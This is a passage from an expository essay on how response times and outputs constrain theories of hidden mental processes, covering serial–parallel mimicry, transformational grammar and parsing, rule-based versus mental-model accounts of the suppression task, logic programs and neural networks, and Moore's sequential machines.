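An experimenter can also slow down particular parts of the task instead of lengthening the list. This approach builds on the work of the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders, who estimated how long a mental operation takes by timing a task with and without it. In 1969 Sternberg proposed the additive factors method, in which the experimenter slows an operation rather than removing it. If two changes to a task slow two separate operations, and one operation follows the other, the delays should add up. Sternberg took additive delays as a sign of separate stages, and any other pattern as a sign that both changes affected the same stage. These inferences assume that the stages are serial.

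Townsend and others later worked out what parallel processes would do in the same experiment. Suppose a person has to check two digits on a screen, and each check takes 100 milliseconds. Dimming the left digit makes its check 30 milliseconds longer, and dimming the right digit makes its check 20 milliseconds longer. The total depends on how the two checks fit together:

| Process | Neither dimmed | Left dimmed | Right dimmed | Both dimmed |
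|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both checks needed | 200 ms | 230 ms | 220 ms | 250 ms |
| Parallel and independent, both checks needed | 100 ms | 130 ms | 120 ms | 130 ms |
| Parallel and independent, answers when one check ends | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms |
| Parallel with shared capacity, both checks needed | 200 ms | 230 ms | 220 ms | 250 ms |

In the serial process, the delays of 30 and 20 milliseconds add up to 50. In an independent parallel process that needs both checks, dimming both digits delays the response by only 30 milliseconds, because the response comes when the slower check ends. Townsend calls this subadditivity. If the person can answer as soon as either check ends, dimming one digit doesn't delay the response, because the other check still ends on time, but dimming both delays it by 20 milliseconds. This is superadditivity, because the joint delay exceeds the sum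 of the separate ones. The table uses fixed times for simplicity, but independent parallel processes still give these two patterns when the times vary from trial to trial.

The method depends on selective influence, the assumption that each change affects only the operation it is meant to affect. The shared-capacity process in the last row violates this assumption. If the right digit is already dim, dimming the left one as well delays the end of the right digit's check from 220 to 240 milliseconds, because the left digit uses half the capacity for longer. The four totals still match those of the serial process, because the shared-capacity process always works at full capacity and the amount of work is the same. An experimenter who sees only the averages and assumes selective influence would conclude that the process is serial. Factorial experiments can therefore rule out independent parallel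 processes, but additive delays don't distinguish a serial process from the shared-capacity process that matched Sternberg's straight line.

The same process can also mimic a serial search when every item shown is a target. A serial search that stops at the first match should take the same time for any number of targets, since it always stops after one comparison. All unlimited-capacity parallel searches and many limited-capacity ones should get faster with more targets, because one of them is more likely to finish early. According to Townsend, experiments of this kind have mostly favoured parallel processing. But if comparison times are exponentially distributed and the targets share a fixed capacity λ, the average time for the first to finish is 1/λ for any number of targets, so it stays constant as in the serial search. White (2026) returned to this design with models that predict errors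 as well as response times, including two versions of a fixed-capacity parallel process.

Interrupting the search tests more directly whether it is serial or parallel. If each item has several features to check, a serial search that stops partway has at most one half-checked item, while a parallel search may have several. In 1983, Townsend and Evans tried to detect half-checked items by asking people for a second response to each item, since partial information should improve a second guess. Their pilot data were compatible with the loosest serial model but harder to reconcile with stricter ones. However, people may base the second guess on their first answer rather than on what they saw. A process that switches rapidly between items would also leave several half-checked, although it works on only one at a time.

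### Counting transformations

In the 1960s, some psychologists hoped to use response times to test a whole theory of grammar. In the Standard Theory, the version of transformational grammar that Chomsky set out in 1965, every sentence has a deep structure, which determines its meaning, and a surface structure, which determines how it sounds. Rules called transformations turn the deep structure into the surface structure. In both "John sang the *Messiah*" and "The *Messiah* was sung by John", the *Messiah* is the object of "sing" in deep structure. The passive sentence needs an extra transformation to make the *Messiah* the subject.

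The derivational theory of complexity predicted that each transformation in a sentence's derivation adds to the time people need to understand it. Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, trace the theory to work by Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller in 1963. The theory assumes that the Standard Theory is the right grammar, that listeners recover the deep structure by running the transformations in reverse, and that they take one step at a time, with each step lasting one unit of time. A passive sentence should therefore take one unit longer than its active counterpart, much as an extra digit adds one comparison to Sternberg's search. Psychologists later made similar predictions about the steps of a proof.

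Chomsky was more cautious about what a grammar describes. He distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in speaking and understanding. In 1968 he wrote that the ordered rules of a grammar should not be taken to describe "the successive acts of a performance model". He and Miller had earlier given the example of a machine that contains all the rules of a grammar but has too little memory to apply them to deeply nested sentences. People seem to have a similar limit. Readers can just about understand "The rat the cat chased died", but most cannot understand "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died", although the same rule builds both. A grammar of competence therefore does not describe behaviour exactly, since it allows sentences that people fail to understand.

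Berwick and Weinberg use the term "type transparency" for the idea that the parser, the mechanism that works out a sentence's structure, closely mirrors the grammar. In the strictest version, a sentence that takes four transformations to derive takes four operations to parse. A looser version allows a five-step derivation to take seven or eight operations, as long as more complex derivations still need more complex parsing. A still looser version requires different kinds of rule to correspond to different kinds of processing. Chomsky's position requires only that the parser compute what the grammar specifies, by any method. The versions range roughly from strong to weak equivalence, and the derivational theory needed one near the strong end.

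Early experiments by McMahon in 1963, and by Gough and by Savin and Perchonock in 1965, seemed to support the theory. In their 1974 book *The Psychology of Language*, Fodor, Bever and Garrett summarized data in which the effects of transformations seemed to be additive. The added difficulty of a sentence that was both negative and passive was roughly the difficulty added by the negative plus that added by the passive. By the logic of additive factors, separate serial steps would produce this pattern.

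Dan Slobin's 1966 experiment provided the strongest evidence against the theory. He showed people pictures of actions with active or passive sentences, and asked them to verify whether each sentence described its picture. Passives took longer than actives only if they were reversible, meaning that either person or thing could sensibly have been the one acting. "John was loved by Mary" is reversible, since John could also love Mary. "The cookies were smelled by John" is not, because cookies can't smell anything. The theory predicted an extra unit of time for both sentences, because they have the same syntactic structure and go through the same passive transformation.

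This result may not be reliable either. In 1973 Forster and Olbrei presented the words of sentences in rapid succession and asked people to decide whether the sentences were intelligible and grammatical. People took significantly longer to judge passives than actives, as the derivational theory predicts, but reversibility made no difference once the experimenters had controlled for the sentences' plausibility. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right. Checking a sentence against a picture requires working out who did what to whom, and a picture may make that easier for some sentences than for others.

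### Changing the grammar or changing the machine

Fodor, Bever and Garrett accepted results like Slobin's and concluded that the grammar is "probably not concretely realized in a perceptual model". In their view, listeners recover both deep and surface structures but use heuristic strategies, not transformations, to get from one to the other. The grammar might serve as a backup when these strategies fail. Or a child might learn the grammar and use it to build a separate procedure for recognizing sentences. Berwick and Weinberg find the backup proposal oddly redundant because it gives each speaker two unrelated systems for the same language.

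In 1978, the linguist Joan Bresnan instead kept the assumption that people parse one step at a time and changed the grammar. In her theory, the mental dictionary stores a pattern for the passive form of a verb, showing which noun phrase plays which role. A listener looks up this pattern instead of moving a noun phrase, so "was sung" takes no more steps than "sang". Reversible passives are slower because their nouns give no clue to who is acting. Berwick and Weinberg point out that this explanation assumes that looking up a pattern takes the same time however complicated the pattern is.

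Berwick and Weinberg kept the transformational grammar but assumed a different machine. They adapted a parser designed by the computer scientist Mitchell Marcus, which usually looks at three items of upcoming input and two parts of the sentence structure it is building. They assumed that it can examine any of these in constant time and carry out a small number of operations at once. In their sketch, the active sentence "The girl kissed the boy" takes about six steps, three for the subject and three for the verb phrase.

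In "The eggplant was kissed", the parser has access to the noun and the verb together. Because "kiss" needs an animate subject and an eggplant is inanimate, the parser does not make "the eggplant" the subject in deep structure. It holds the phrase until it recognizes the passive form "was kissed", then attaches the verb and puts "the eggplant" in the object position at the same time. Attaching the verb, finding the displaced phrase and placing it would take three operations in sequence, compared with one for an active sentence. Because the parser does them together, they count as a single step, and the passive takes as long as the active.

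"The boy was kissed" contains no such cue, because a boy can kiss. The parser first makes "the boy" the subject in deep structure. When the passive verb shows that this was wrong, the parser needs an extra step to retrieve the phrase and move it. Reversible passives therefore take longer and non-reversible ones don't, as Slobin found. Yet the parser uses the passive transformation for both kinds of passive.

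The same parser can also produce Forster and Olbrei's result. If it cannot use information about which verbs need animate subjects, it makes the same mistake with every passive and always needs the extra step. Berwick and Weinberg acknowledge this and take no position on whose data are right. One grammar can thus fit two conflicting results after a small change to the parser, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn how people parse. But it supports Berwick and Weinberg's main claim, that response times alone were not enough to decide between transformational grammar and Bresnan's alternative. A grammar specifies a number of steps. To turn that number into a time, a researcher also needs a theory of the machine, including which operations it can do at the same time and how long each one takes. Anyone who treats the number of tokens a language model writes as a measure of time needs such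 a theory too.

Some possible results would also contradict their proposal. The parser can handle a passive in one step because the displaced phrase is always close to the verb. In a question, the word "what" can be much further from its verb, as in "What did Mary say that Peter thought that John sang?" The parser can't cover an unlimited distance in one step, so such questions should take longer as the distance grows. Bresnan's theory makes a similar distinction between passives and questions, so this result would support limited parallel processing but wouldn't show which grammar is right.

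### Stabler's criticism

Edward Stabler replied that Berwick and Weinberg had treated transformational grammar as what he called a "first level" theory, which corresponds to the top level of Marr's scheme, and he saw difficulties in reading the grammar that way. Berwick and Weinberg (1985) answered in *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar* that they had never committed themselves to this reading. They had described a range of possible relations between grammar and parser, and had noted that the grammar and parser don't match exactly even in their inputs and outputs. For example, people can make sense of some ungrammatical sentences and fail to understand some grammatical ones.

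Stabler also argued that even a close match between grammar and parser would be puzzling. Linguists look for the simplest system of rules that describes all languages, but he argued that simplicity is not a psychological standard, and that a compact set of rules might take longer to use. Marr could appeal to efficiency in his theory of vision because there is evidence that human vision is efficient, but Stabler knew of no comparable evidence that people store their language in the most compact form.

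Berwick and Weinberg reply that linguists value simple rules because children can learn them. A child hears "The man was kissed" and "The man was talked about", but never concludes that "The man was talked to Mary about by the child" is also English. If the passive rule contained detailed conditions to exclude such sentences, it is hard to see how the child could learn those conditions without being told which sentences are wrong. Later versions of the grammar reduced the rule to "move a noun phrase" and left the exclusions to universal principles that the child does not have to learn. Stabler anticipated this reply and asked why linguists also want the universal principles to be concise if nobody has to learn them. Berwick and Weinberg quote Chomsky's remark that finding elegant principles and finding learnable grammars are different concerns, and maintain that simplicity matters to the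 theory only because of learnability.

Learnability explains why a grammar could be a psychological theory of what children acquire. To extend this to parsing, Berwick and Weinberg add the working hypothesis that people use a single representation of their language for learning, speaking and understanding. They say that anyone who disagrees has to provide evidence, which seems to put too much of the burden on their opponents. Fodor, Bever and Garrett had already suggested that children might learn a grammar and then build a separate recognition procedure from it, and such a procedure could be faster because it is less compact. Berwick and Weinberg's hypothesis is a reasonable way to narrow down the parsers worth testing, but neither the facts about learning nor the response times for passives show that adult listeners use the grammar in the form they learned it.

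## Logics of human deduction

Some psychologists think that people know the rules of a logic unconsciously and apply them one at a time. If so, people should take longer to reach a conclusion that has a longer proof, and should miss it more often. This view is much like the derivational theory of complexity for grammar. Other psychologists agree that people often reach valid conclusions but deny that they do so by applying rules of proof.

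### Rules and models

Martin Braine proposed that people share a "mental logic", a small stock of simple inference patterns that they apply with little effort. These include inferring Q from "P or Q" and "not P", and inferring Q from "if P, then Q" and P (modus ponens). Lance Rips turned a similar theory into a computer program called PSYCOP. It applies some rules forwards, as soon as their premises are available, and others only backwards, when they help it reach a goal, so it combines the two kinds of chaining used on the A-to-F problem.

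Suppose that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she will not study late in the library. It follows that she has no essay to write. Logicians call this inference modus tollens, and PSYCOP has no single rule for it. To prove that she has no essay, the program assumes that she has one. It then applies modus ponens to get "she will study late", and rejects the assumption because this result contradicts the second premise. The proof takes three steps, while an ordinary modus ponens problem takes one.

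According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory, people reason by building mental models rather than by applying rules of inference. Each model represents one possible situation in which the premises are true. People draw a conclusion from these models and then check whether another model of the premises contradicts it. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues have written programs based on the theory, including mReasoner, which researchers have since fitted to language models' answers.

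For the sentence about the essay, people start with one explicit model, in which the student has an essay and studies late, and a mental note that there are other possibilities. If they learn that she has an essay, they can immediately conclude from the model that she will study late. If they learn instead that she will not study late, they have to discard that model, and nothing seems to follow. To find the valid conclusion, they must spell out all three possibilities: an essay and late study, no essay and late study, and no essay and no late study. Only the last is compatible with her not studying late, so she has no essay.

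The three possibilities are the rows of the truth table in which the conditional is true. Someone who follows either procedure without mistakes will therefore give the answers of classical logic, and the two theories are weakly equivalent on problems like this one. Both theories also predict that modus tollens will take longer and produce more errors than modus ponens, because it requires three steps or three models instead of one.

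Stenning and van Lambalgen's *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* reports an experiment by Dieussaert and colleagues that used this sentence, in which 90% of people drew the modus ponens conclusion and 69% drew the modus tollens conclusion. Both theories fit the errors and predict the same wrong answer, that nothing follows. According to one, people give this answer when they don't think of making a supposition, and according to the other, when they stop at their first model.

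PSYCOP can also match the percentages. Rips assumed that each rule is available to a person only some of the time. If modus ponens is available 90% of the time and the strategy of supposing and rejecting 77% of the time, and the two are independent, people will solve 0.90 × 0.77, or about 69%, of modus tollens problems. The 77% comes from the modus tollens result itself, so this calculation doesn't test the theory. A test would check whether the same number works for other problems that need a supposition.

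People also draw conclusions that classical logic rejects. Participants were told that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late. When also told that she will study late, 53% concluded that she had an essay to write, a fallacy called affirming the consequent. When told instead that she had no essay, 49% concluded that she would not study late, which is denying the antecedent. Mental model theory explains the first fallacy easily, since the only explicit model of someone studying late includes an essay. It needs an extra assumption to explain the second, because "no essay" eliminates that model and leaves no other explicit model to draw a conclusion from. Rule theories have no rule for either fallacy, so their supporters have to say that people take "if" to mean more than it strictly does.

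In other problems, the number of steps differs from the number of models. Given A and the rules A → B, B → C and C → D, a reasoner needs three applications of modus ponens to reach D, but only one explicit model, in which all four propositions are true. Adding another rule to the chain adds a step but no model. Timing people on longer chains may not distinguish the theories, however, because fitting another proposition into a model may also take time, and both theories would then predict slower answers.

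The opposite happens with the premises "A or B", "C or D" and "not A", from which B follows in one step. If "or" allows both, each disjunction covers three possibilities, so a person who combines the disjunctions first must consider nine models. A person who starts with "A or B" and "not A" needs only one. Like the number of transformations in a sentence, neither count by itself predicts how long a person will take.

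Lee, who examined Johnson-Laird's account of syllogisms in 1987, thought that it lacked enough empirical support. His main complaint was that nobody could distinguish its models from certain other kinds at the level of theory where the difference was supposed to matter. Stenning and van Lambalgen call the contrast between models and rules "spurious". In their view, the main difficulty comes from classical logic itself, because checking that an inference is valid means searching through every model of the premises, which burdens working memory in either format. They give the example of a syllogism that even students with some training in logic find hard without pencil and paper: no A is B, and some B is C, so some A is not C. (It is invalid, because every A might be C without being B.)

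### The suppression task

In 1989, the psychologist Ruth Byrne reported an experiment that seemed to count against rule theories. She gave people the sentence "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and told them that the student had an essay to write. Nearly everyone concluded that the student would study late. Byrne then added a second conditional, which gave some people an additional requirement, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", and others an alternative reason, "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library".

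The additional requirement made many people withdraw the conclusion, while the alternative reason did not. Stenning and van Lambalgen use the figures of Dieussaert and colleagues, whose version of the experiment had more statistical power than Byrne's. The table gives the percentage of people who drew each conclusion:

| Inference | One conditional | With an alternative reason | With an additional requirement |
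|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, so late study (modus ponens) | 90% | 94% | 60% |
| No late study, so no essay (modus tollens) | 69% | 69% | 44% |
| Late study, so an essay (affirming the consequent) | 53% | 16% | 55% |
| No essay, so no late study (denying the antecedent) | 49% | 22% | 49% |

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. People, however, sometimes suppress a valid inference when given another premise. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* explains that some researchers therefore conclude that some human reasoning is better described by a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can cancel a conclusion.

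Byrne concluded that people do not blindly apply rules such as Rips's. She thought they use their general knowledge to build different models of sentences that look alike. With the textbook sentence, they represent the premises as "if she has an essay or a textbook, she will study late". With the library sentence, they represent them as "if she has an essay and the library is open, she will study late", so having an essay isn't enough.

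However, this explanation fits rule theories just as well. If people first interpret the premises as "if she has an essay and the library is open", they cannot apply modus ponens until they know that the library is open, so they have not broken the rule. The experiment shows that rule theories need an account of interpretation, which Byrne rightly said they had neglected, but not that people reason without rules.

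Interpretation is central to Stenning and van Lambalgen's account. A notice on the London Underground tells passengers to press the alarm button in an emergency, and says that the driver will stop if any part of the train is in a station. Read literally, the second sentence means that a train in a station could never leave. Readers instead understand that the driver will stop if someone presses the button and part of the train is in a station. They combine the conditions of the two sentences without being told to. The account first appeared in *Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic* (2005), which describes a hearer as normally trying to accommodate the truth of everything a speaker says.

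### The premises as a logic program

On Stenning and van Lambalgen's account, people often treat a conditional as a rule with exceptions. "If a glass is dropped on a hard surface, it will break" is reasonable to say even though someone might catch the glass. "If p, then q" therefore becomes p ∧ ¬ab → q, or "if p, and nothing abnormal is the case, then q". People also use closed-world reasoning, assuming that something is false if they have no grounds for it. If a timetable lists no train from Edinburgh to London between 5:00 and 5:10, a traveller concludes that there isn't one.

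A logic program is a finite set of rules of this form. Let p stand for "she has an essay" and q for "she will study late". With one conditional, the program is:

- ⊤ → p (she has an essay; ⊤ is always true)
- p ∧ ¬ab → q (if she has an essay and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late)
- ⊥ → ab (⊥ is always false, so this rule never makes ab true, but it allows the assumption that ab is false)

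Every proposition starts undecided. An operator T then updates them all at once, using the values from the previous round. It makes a proposition true if at least one rule for it has a true left side. It makes the proposition false if there are rules for it and all of them have false left sides. Otherwise the proposition is undecided.

In the first update, p becomes true and ab becomes false. In the second, q becomes true because p is true and ab is false. A third update changes nothing, so the program has reached a fixed point, a state that T leaves unchanged. This is the least fixed point because it assigns truth values only where the program requires them. A program with n rules reaches it in at most n + 1 steps. Since q is true at this fixed point, "she will study late" follows.

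Now add the sentence about the library, with r for "the library is open". It contributes the rule r ∧ ¬ab′ → q, with its own abnormality ab′ and the rule ⊥ → ab′. General knowledge contributes two more rules. A closed library would prevent her from studying there, so ¬r → ab. An open library gives her no reason to go if she has no work, so ¬p → ab′. The updates now run as follows:

| Update | Essay (p) | Library open (r) | ab | ab′ | Studies late (q) |
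|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | true | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | true | undecided | undecided | false | undecided |
| 3 | true | undecided | undecided | false | undecided |

The second update makes ab′ false because, with p true, both rules for ab′ have false left sides. The program doesn't determine whether the library is open, so ab and q stay undecided, and the program no longer supports the conclusion. With the added premise that the library is open, r would become true in the first update, both abnormalities would become false in the second, and q would become true in the third.

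The textbook sentence suggests no obstacle, so it comes without the two linking rules. Both abnormalities are false after the first update and q is true after the second, whether or not she has a textbook, so the modus ponens inference is not suppressed.

The same method makes denying the antecedent a valid inference. If she has no essay, p is false in the program with one conditional, and q is also false because its only rule fails. Adding the textbook sentence leaves q undecided, because she may have a textbook to read. If the library sentence is added instead, the lack of an essay makes ab′ true, which blocks the second rule for q, so q is false.

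Inferences from q back to p need another mechanism. Stenning and van Lambalgen treat "she will study late" as a requirement that q succeed, and work backwards through the rules that end in q to find what else must be true. With one conditional, she must have an essay. With the textbook sentence added, she must have an essay or a textbook, so it no longer follows that she has an essay. With the library sentence added instead, she must have an essay and the library must be open, so it still follows. Modus tollens starts from the requirement that q fail. With the textbook sentence, she must have neither an essay nor a textbook, so it still follows that she has no essay. With the library sentence, she has no essay or the library is closed, so that conclusion no longer follows.

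The program correctly picks out the four percentages that fall sharply when people receive a second conditional, and the four that don't. It does not explain why 60% of people still draw the modus ponens conclusion with the library sentence. The percentages are also averages over groups, so they don't show whether any one person follows this pattern throughout. Stenning and van Lambalgen say that people who keep the conclusion interpret the premises in various ways, and hardly ever keep it because they are applying classical logic. The program therefore exactly describes the answers of an imagined reasoner with one particular interpretation, but only roughly describes the people in the experiment.

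### Networks that settle into a conclusion

Stenning and van Lambalgen also propose that networks of neurons could carry out this computation. *Role of Logic in Cognitive Science* (Balcerak, 2018) describes the kind of artificial neuron involved. It adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the total reaches a threshold, unless an active inhibitory connection shuts it off. With two inputs of weight one, it computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one.

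A network can represent three truth values by giving each proposition one neuron for "true" and another for "false", with both inactive while the proposition is undecided. The "true" neuron for late study would become active only when it received input from both the "true" neuron for the essay and the "false" neuron for the abnormality. If all neurons update together, each update corresponds to one application of T, and the network becomes stable when these applications reach the program's least fixed point. The program therefore describes the network's intermediate states as well as its final one.

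A network's ability to do this is weak evidence that brains do it. Balcerak cites a result by Hölldobler and Kalinke that every logic program can be computed by some three-layer network, so this ability doesn't distinguish the programs that fit the suppression task from any others. Stenning and van Lambalgen make a somewhat better argument by comparing whole families of logics. Some other nonmonotonic systems have to check repeatedly that their assumptions are consistent, or have no operator like T to iterate, and Stenning and van Lambalgen think this makes them harder to build from neurons.

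The philosopher and logician Hannes Leitgeb worked in the opposite direction, starting with a type of network and asking which logic describes it. Balkenius and Gärdenfors had already argued in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (1991) that the activity of some networks amounts to nonmonotonic inference. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb proved exact results for a simpler kind, the inhibition network. Each node is active or inactive. Excitatory connections run from one node to another, and inhibitory connections run from a node to an excitatory connection, which they can block. A node is active after an update if the input keeps it active, or if an active node excites it through a connection that no active node is blocking.

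One of his examples has four nodes. Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Beliefs correspond to patterns of active nodes: node 1 for "bird", nodes 1 and 2 for "can fly", nodes 1 and 3 for "has wings", and nodes 1 and 4 for "penguin". If the input is "bird", nodes 2 and 3 become active, and the final state contains the patterns for "can fly" and "has wings". If the input is "penguin", node 4 blocks the connection to node 2, and only node 3 becomes active. The final state then contains the patterns for "has wings" and "cannot fly", which consists of nodes 3 and 4, the nodes outside the "can fly" pattern. Adding the information that the bird is a penguin removes the conclusion that it can fly, just as added information removes a conclusion in the suppression task.

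Leitgeb showed that five logics studied by Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor each describe a class of these networks exactly. The formulas of these logics have the form "if A, then normally B".

| Logic | Characteristic rule | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| C | If A normally gives both B and C, then "A and B" normally gives C | Finite networks that settle on every input that stands for a belief |
| CL | C, plus: if a chain of normal inferences leads back to its start, any statement in it normally gives any other | The same, without cycles |
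| P | CL, plus: if A and B each normally give C, so does "A or B" | Networks without cycles in which activating more belief-carrying nodes can turn another such node off but never on |
| CM | C, plus: if B normally gives C, anything that implies B normally gives C | The networks for C, without inhibitory connections |
| M | C, plus: if A normally gives B, then "not B" normally gives "not A" | The networks for P, without inhibitory connections |

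The networks for P and M must also represent "or" and "not" in a prescribed way. "Exactly" means that the inferences of every network in the class obey the logic's rules, and that every consistent set of "normally" statements that obeys those rules is the set of inferences of some network in the class. When Leitgeb removes the inhibitory connections, an extra premise can no longer cancel a conclusion, so a property of the wiring corresponds directly to a property of the logic.

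### The end state and the route to it

These exact results concern only the state a network settles into, not the states it passes through on the way. Leitgeb defines "if A, then normally B" as true of a network if the network, given the pattern for A as constant input, settles into a state that contains the pattern for B.

Two networks that differ only in those states can be built from three nodes of the bird example, leaving out the penguin node. In one network, node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3 directly. In the other, node 1 excites node 2, and node 2 excites node 3. Given any input that includes node 1, both networks end with all three nodes on, so they give the same conclusions about birds. But if node 1 is the only input, the first network activates nodes 2 and 3 together, while the second activates node 2 before node 3. If an experimenter held node 2 off, node 3 would still come on in the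 first network but not in the second.

Another kind of logical description does follow each step. Leitgeb proved that every finite inhibition network has a corresponding logic program whose operator gives the network's next state from any current state. For the four-node example, the program needs only two rules besides the input: "node 3 if node 1" and "node 2 if node 1 and not node 4". He also translated programs into networks, though this requires adding nodes and assuming that a signal passes through them in one unit of time.

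The same network therefore has two logical descriptions. One is the program, which describes every transition using letters that stand for nodes. The other is the logic of "normally" statements, which is about birds and penguins and describes only the final state. Leitgeb points out that in general it is impossible to read any content into a single connection. A researcher who finds that a network's conclusions obey system C should not expect to find the system's rules, or even sentences about birds, in the network's individual parts.

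In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts used logic to describe neural activity step by step. As Balcerak explains, they wrote formulas with times in them, such as N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t − 1) ∧ N₂(t − 1), which means that neuron 3 fires at one moment if and only if neurons 1 and 2 both fired at the moment before. This is ordinary propositional logic, but the formula describes a transition because its letters refer to particular times. So what a logic describes depends on what its letters stand for as well as on its rules.

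*Logic Programming Semantics for Causal Processes* (Weitkämper, 2026) distinguishes precisely between the steps a process takes and the state it ends in. A process is a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. It is compatible with a logic program if it starts with every proposition false and then, at each step, applies the program's rules to some of the propositions and leaves the rest unchanged. It can choose the propositions in any order, but it must keep returning to each one. Its eventual state, if it has one, is the state it reaches and never leaves.

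Weitkämper proves that, for programs without negation, every compatible process reaches the same eventual state. The five rules of the A-to-F problem, together with A, form such a program. A process that derives one letter at a time and a process that works in rounds both end with all six letters true. The program determines this final state but not the order in which the letters are derived, and the same ambiguity produces serial–parallel mimicry in reaction times.

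Negation can make the order of updates matter. In one of Weitkämper's examples, a program says that a is true, that b is true if a is not, and that b stays true once it is true. If a process updates both letters at once, a was still false before the update, so b becomes true and stays true. If it updates a first, b never becomes true. The program alone therefore does not determine even the eventual state.

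The programs for the suppression task also contain negation, so the theorem does not cover them. But the third truth value avoids the problem when every proposition starts as undecided. In the example above, a becomes true and b stays undecided in either order, because "not a" is never true. When all propositions start as undecided, the operator T never reverses a value once it has been set, so any order of updates that keeps returning to every proposition ends at the same least fixed point. The theory's predictions about answers are therefore more robust, but the answers contain no information about the order in which people settle the propositions.

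PSYCOP makes a more specific claim about which statements a reasoner derives and which goals they set along the way. Mental-model theory also describes a procedure, but its intermediate states are possibilities rather than lines of a proof. To make the same kind of claim, Stenning and van Lambalgen would have to say that people go through the successive states that T produces, not only that they give the answers at its fixed point.

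### Fitting old answers and predicting new ones

Stenning and van Lambalgen knew the results of the suppression task when they chose their rules, so fitting those results is not evidence that people use the rules. They also had considerable freedom in that choice. For example, they linked a closed library to an abnormality because modus ponens would otherwise have stayed intact. Dieussaert and colleagues found that the rate of denying the antecedent stayed at 49% when the library sentence was added. In data that Judith Pijnacker collected in Nijmegen, the rate fell from 42% to 19%. Stenning and van Lambalgen can fit this fall too, by supposing that people think of other reasons to visit the library, so that the lack of an essay no longer makes ab′ true. Because their account can explain both a fall and no change, neither result supports it much.

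They do have some independent evidence for this change of interpretation. In a recorded conversation, one person said the library sentence suggested "there could be another reason" for the student to go, such as a book, some research or someone she fancied. Others said they could not draw the modus ponens conclusion until they knew whether a further condition was met. The researchers also wanted to find people who explicitly set aside an exception because nobody had mentioned it, but they admit that such remarks are rare. The conversations support the claim that people think about exceptions, but they show little about how people compute a conclusion from them.

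The best reply to the objection is that the theory makes predictions about data that played no part in the choice of rules. The theory separates two uses of closed-world reasoning. One assumes that there are no exceptions until something, such as the sentence about the library, suggests them. The other assumes that the reasons mentioned are the only ones, which leads people to affirm the consequent. A person might be good at one and bad at the other. In Pijnacker's data, the library sentence cut modus ponens from 99% to 55% and modus tollens from 86% to 48%, yet only 19% of people affirmed the consequent when there was one conditional. These people responded strongly to possible exceptions but rarely assumed that an essay was the only reason to study late.

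Stenning and van Lambalgen predicted the opposite combination in people with autism. They had analysed several standard tests for autism and concluded that these require the same handling of exceptions as the suppression task. One was the false-belief task, in which a child has to say where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. They therefore expected people with autism to find it hard to revise a rule when a new sentence suggests an exception, and so to keep more of their modus ponens and modus tollens conclusions. They expected no special difficulty with alternative reasons. They report that an experiment confirmed this pattern.

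A logic chosen only to match the percentages in the original task would have given no reason to test people with autism. Like Evans's evidence from loss, the result suggests that a single capacity contributes to several inferences and that people can lack it while keeping a related one. This supports the distinction between exceptions and alternative reasons, but it does not show that people compute a least fixed point, because a rule theory or a mental-model theory could include the same distinction.

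The theory also predicts that inferences from q back to p are harder, because they need backward reasoning as well as the forward updates. The lower rate for modus tollens fits this prediction, but PSYCOP and mental models predict it too. Counting updates gives a more distinctive prediction. q becomes true in the third update with the library sentence and the information that the library is open, but in the second with the textbook sentence. If people update all the propositions together and each round takes about the same time, they should be slower to accept the conclusion in the library case, even when they all eventually accept it. An experimenter would have to allow for the time needed to read the extra premise. A delay would still not identify T as the mechanism, since someone using modus ponens would also need an extra step to establish that both conditions hold.

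## What output sequences reveal about a hidden machine

A reaction time is a single number for a whole process. A machine that produces an output at every step gives an observer more information. In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can feed symbols into a sealed box and write down the symbols that come out, but can't look inside. The box has a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves it from its present state to a next state, and each state has a fixed output. Moore asked whether the experimenter could find out which machine was in the box and which state it had started in.

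### Two machines that report parity

Suppose the inputs are the letters a and b, and after each letter the box shows "odd" or "even", depending on how many b's it has received. This output is called the parity of the string. The smallest machine that can produce it has two states, Even and Odd. Reading b switches the state, and reading a leaves it unchanged.

Another machine counts b's modulo four. It has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and each b moves it up one state, or from 3 back to 0. It shows "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

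| Letter received | (start) | b | b | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | Even | Odd | Even | Even | Odd | Even | Odd |
| Four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of both | even | odd | even | even | odd | even | odd |

The four-state machine tracks whether the number of b's is a multiple of four, but this never affects its output. Whatever letters come next, it gives the same outputs from state 0 as from state 2, and from state 1 as from state 3, so no experiment of any length can distinguish the two machines.

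The two machines meet Buller's definition of strong equivalence in only one direction. Every state of the four-state machine has exactly one counterpart in the two-state machine (Even for 0 and 2, Odd for 1 and 3), and the transitions match. The reverse mapping fails because Even would need both 0 and 2 as counterparts. The two-state machine therefore describes each step of the four-state machine correctly but doesn't distinguish 0 from 2 or 1 from 3.

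The distinction matters if something breaks. Suppose that b no longer moves either machine out of its last state, which is Odd in the two-state machine and 3 in the four-state machine. The two-state machine gives its first wrong answer at the second b, and the four-state machine at the fourth. Overwriting a state is less informative, because changing a 0 to a 2 inside the working four-state machine would not affect any later output. An experimenter would have to read the state itself to detect the change.

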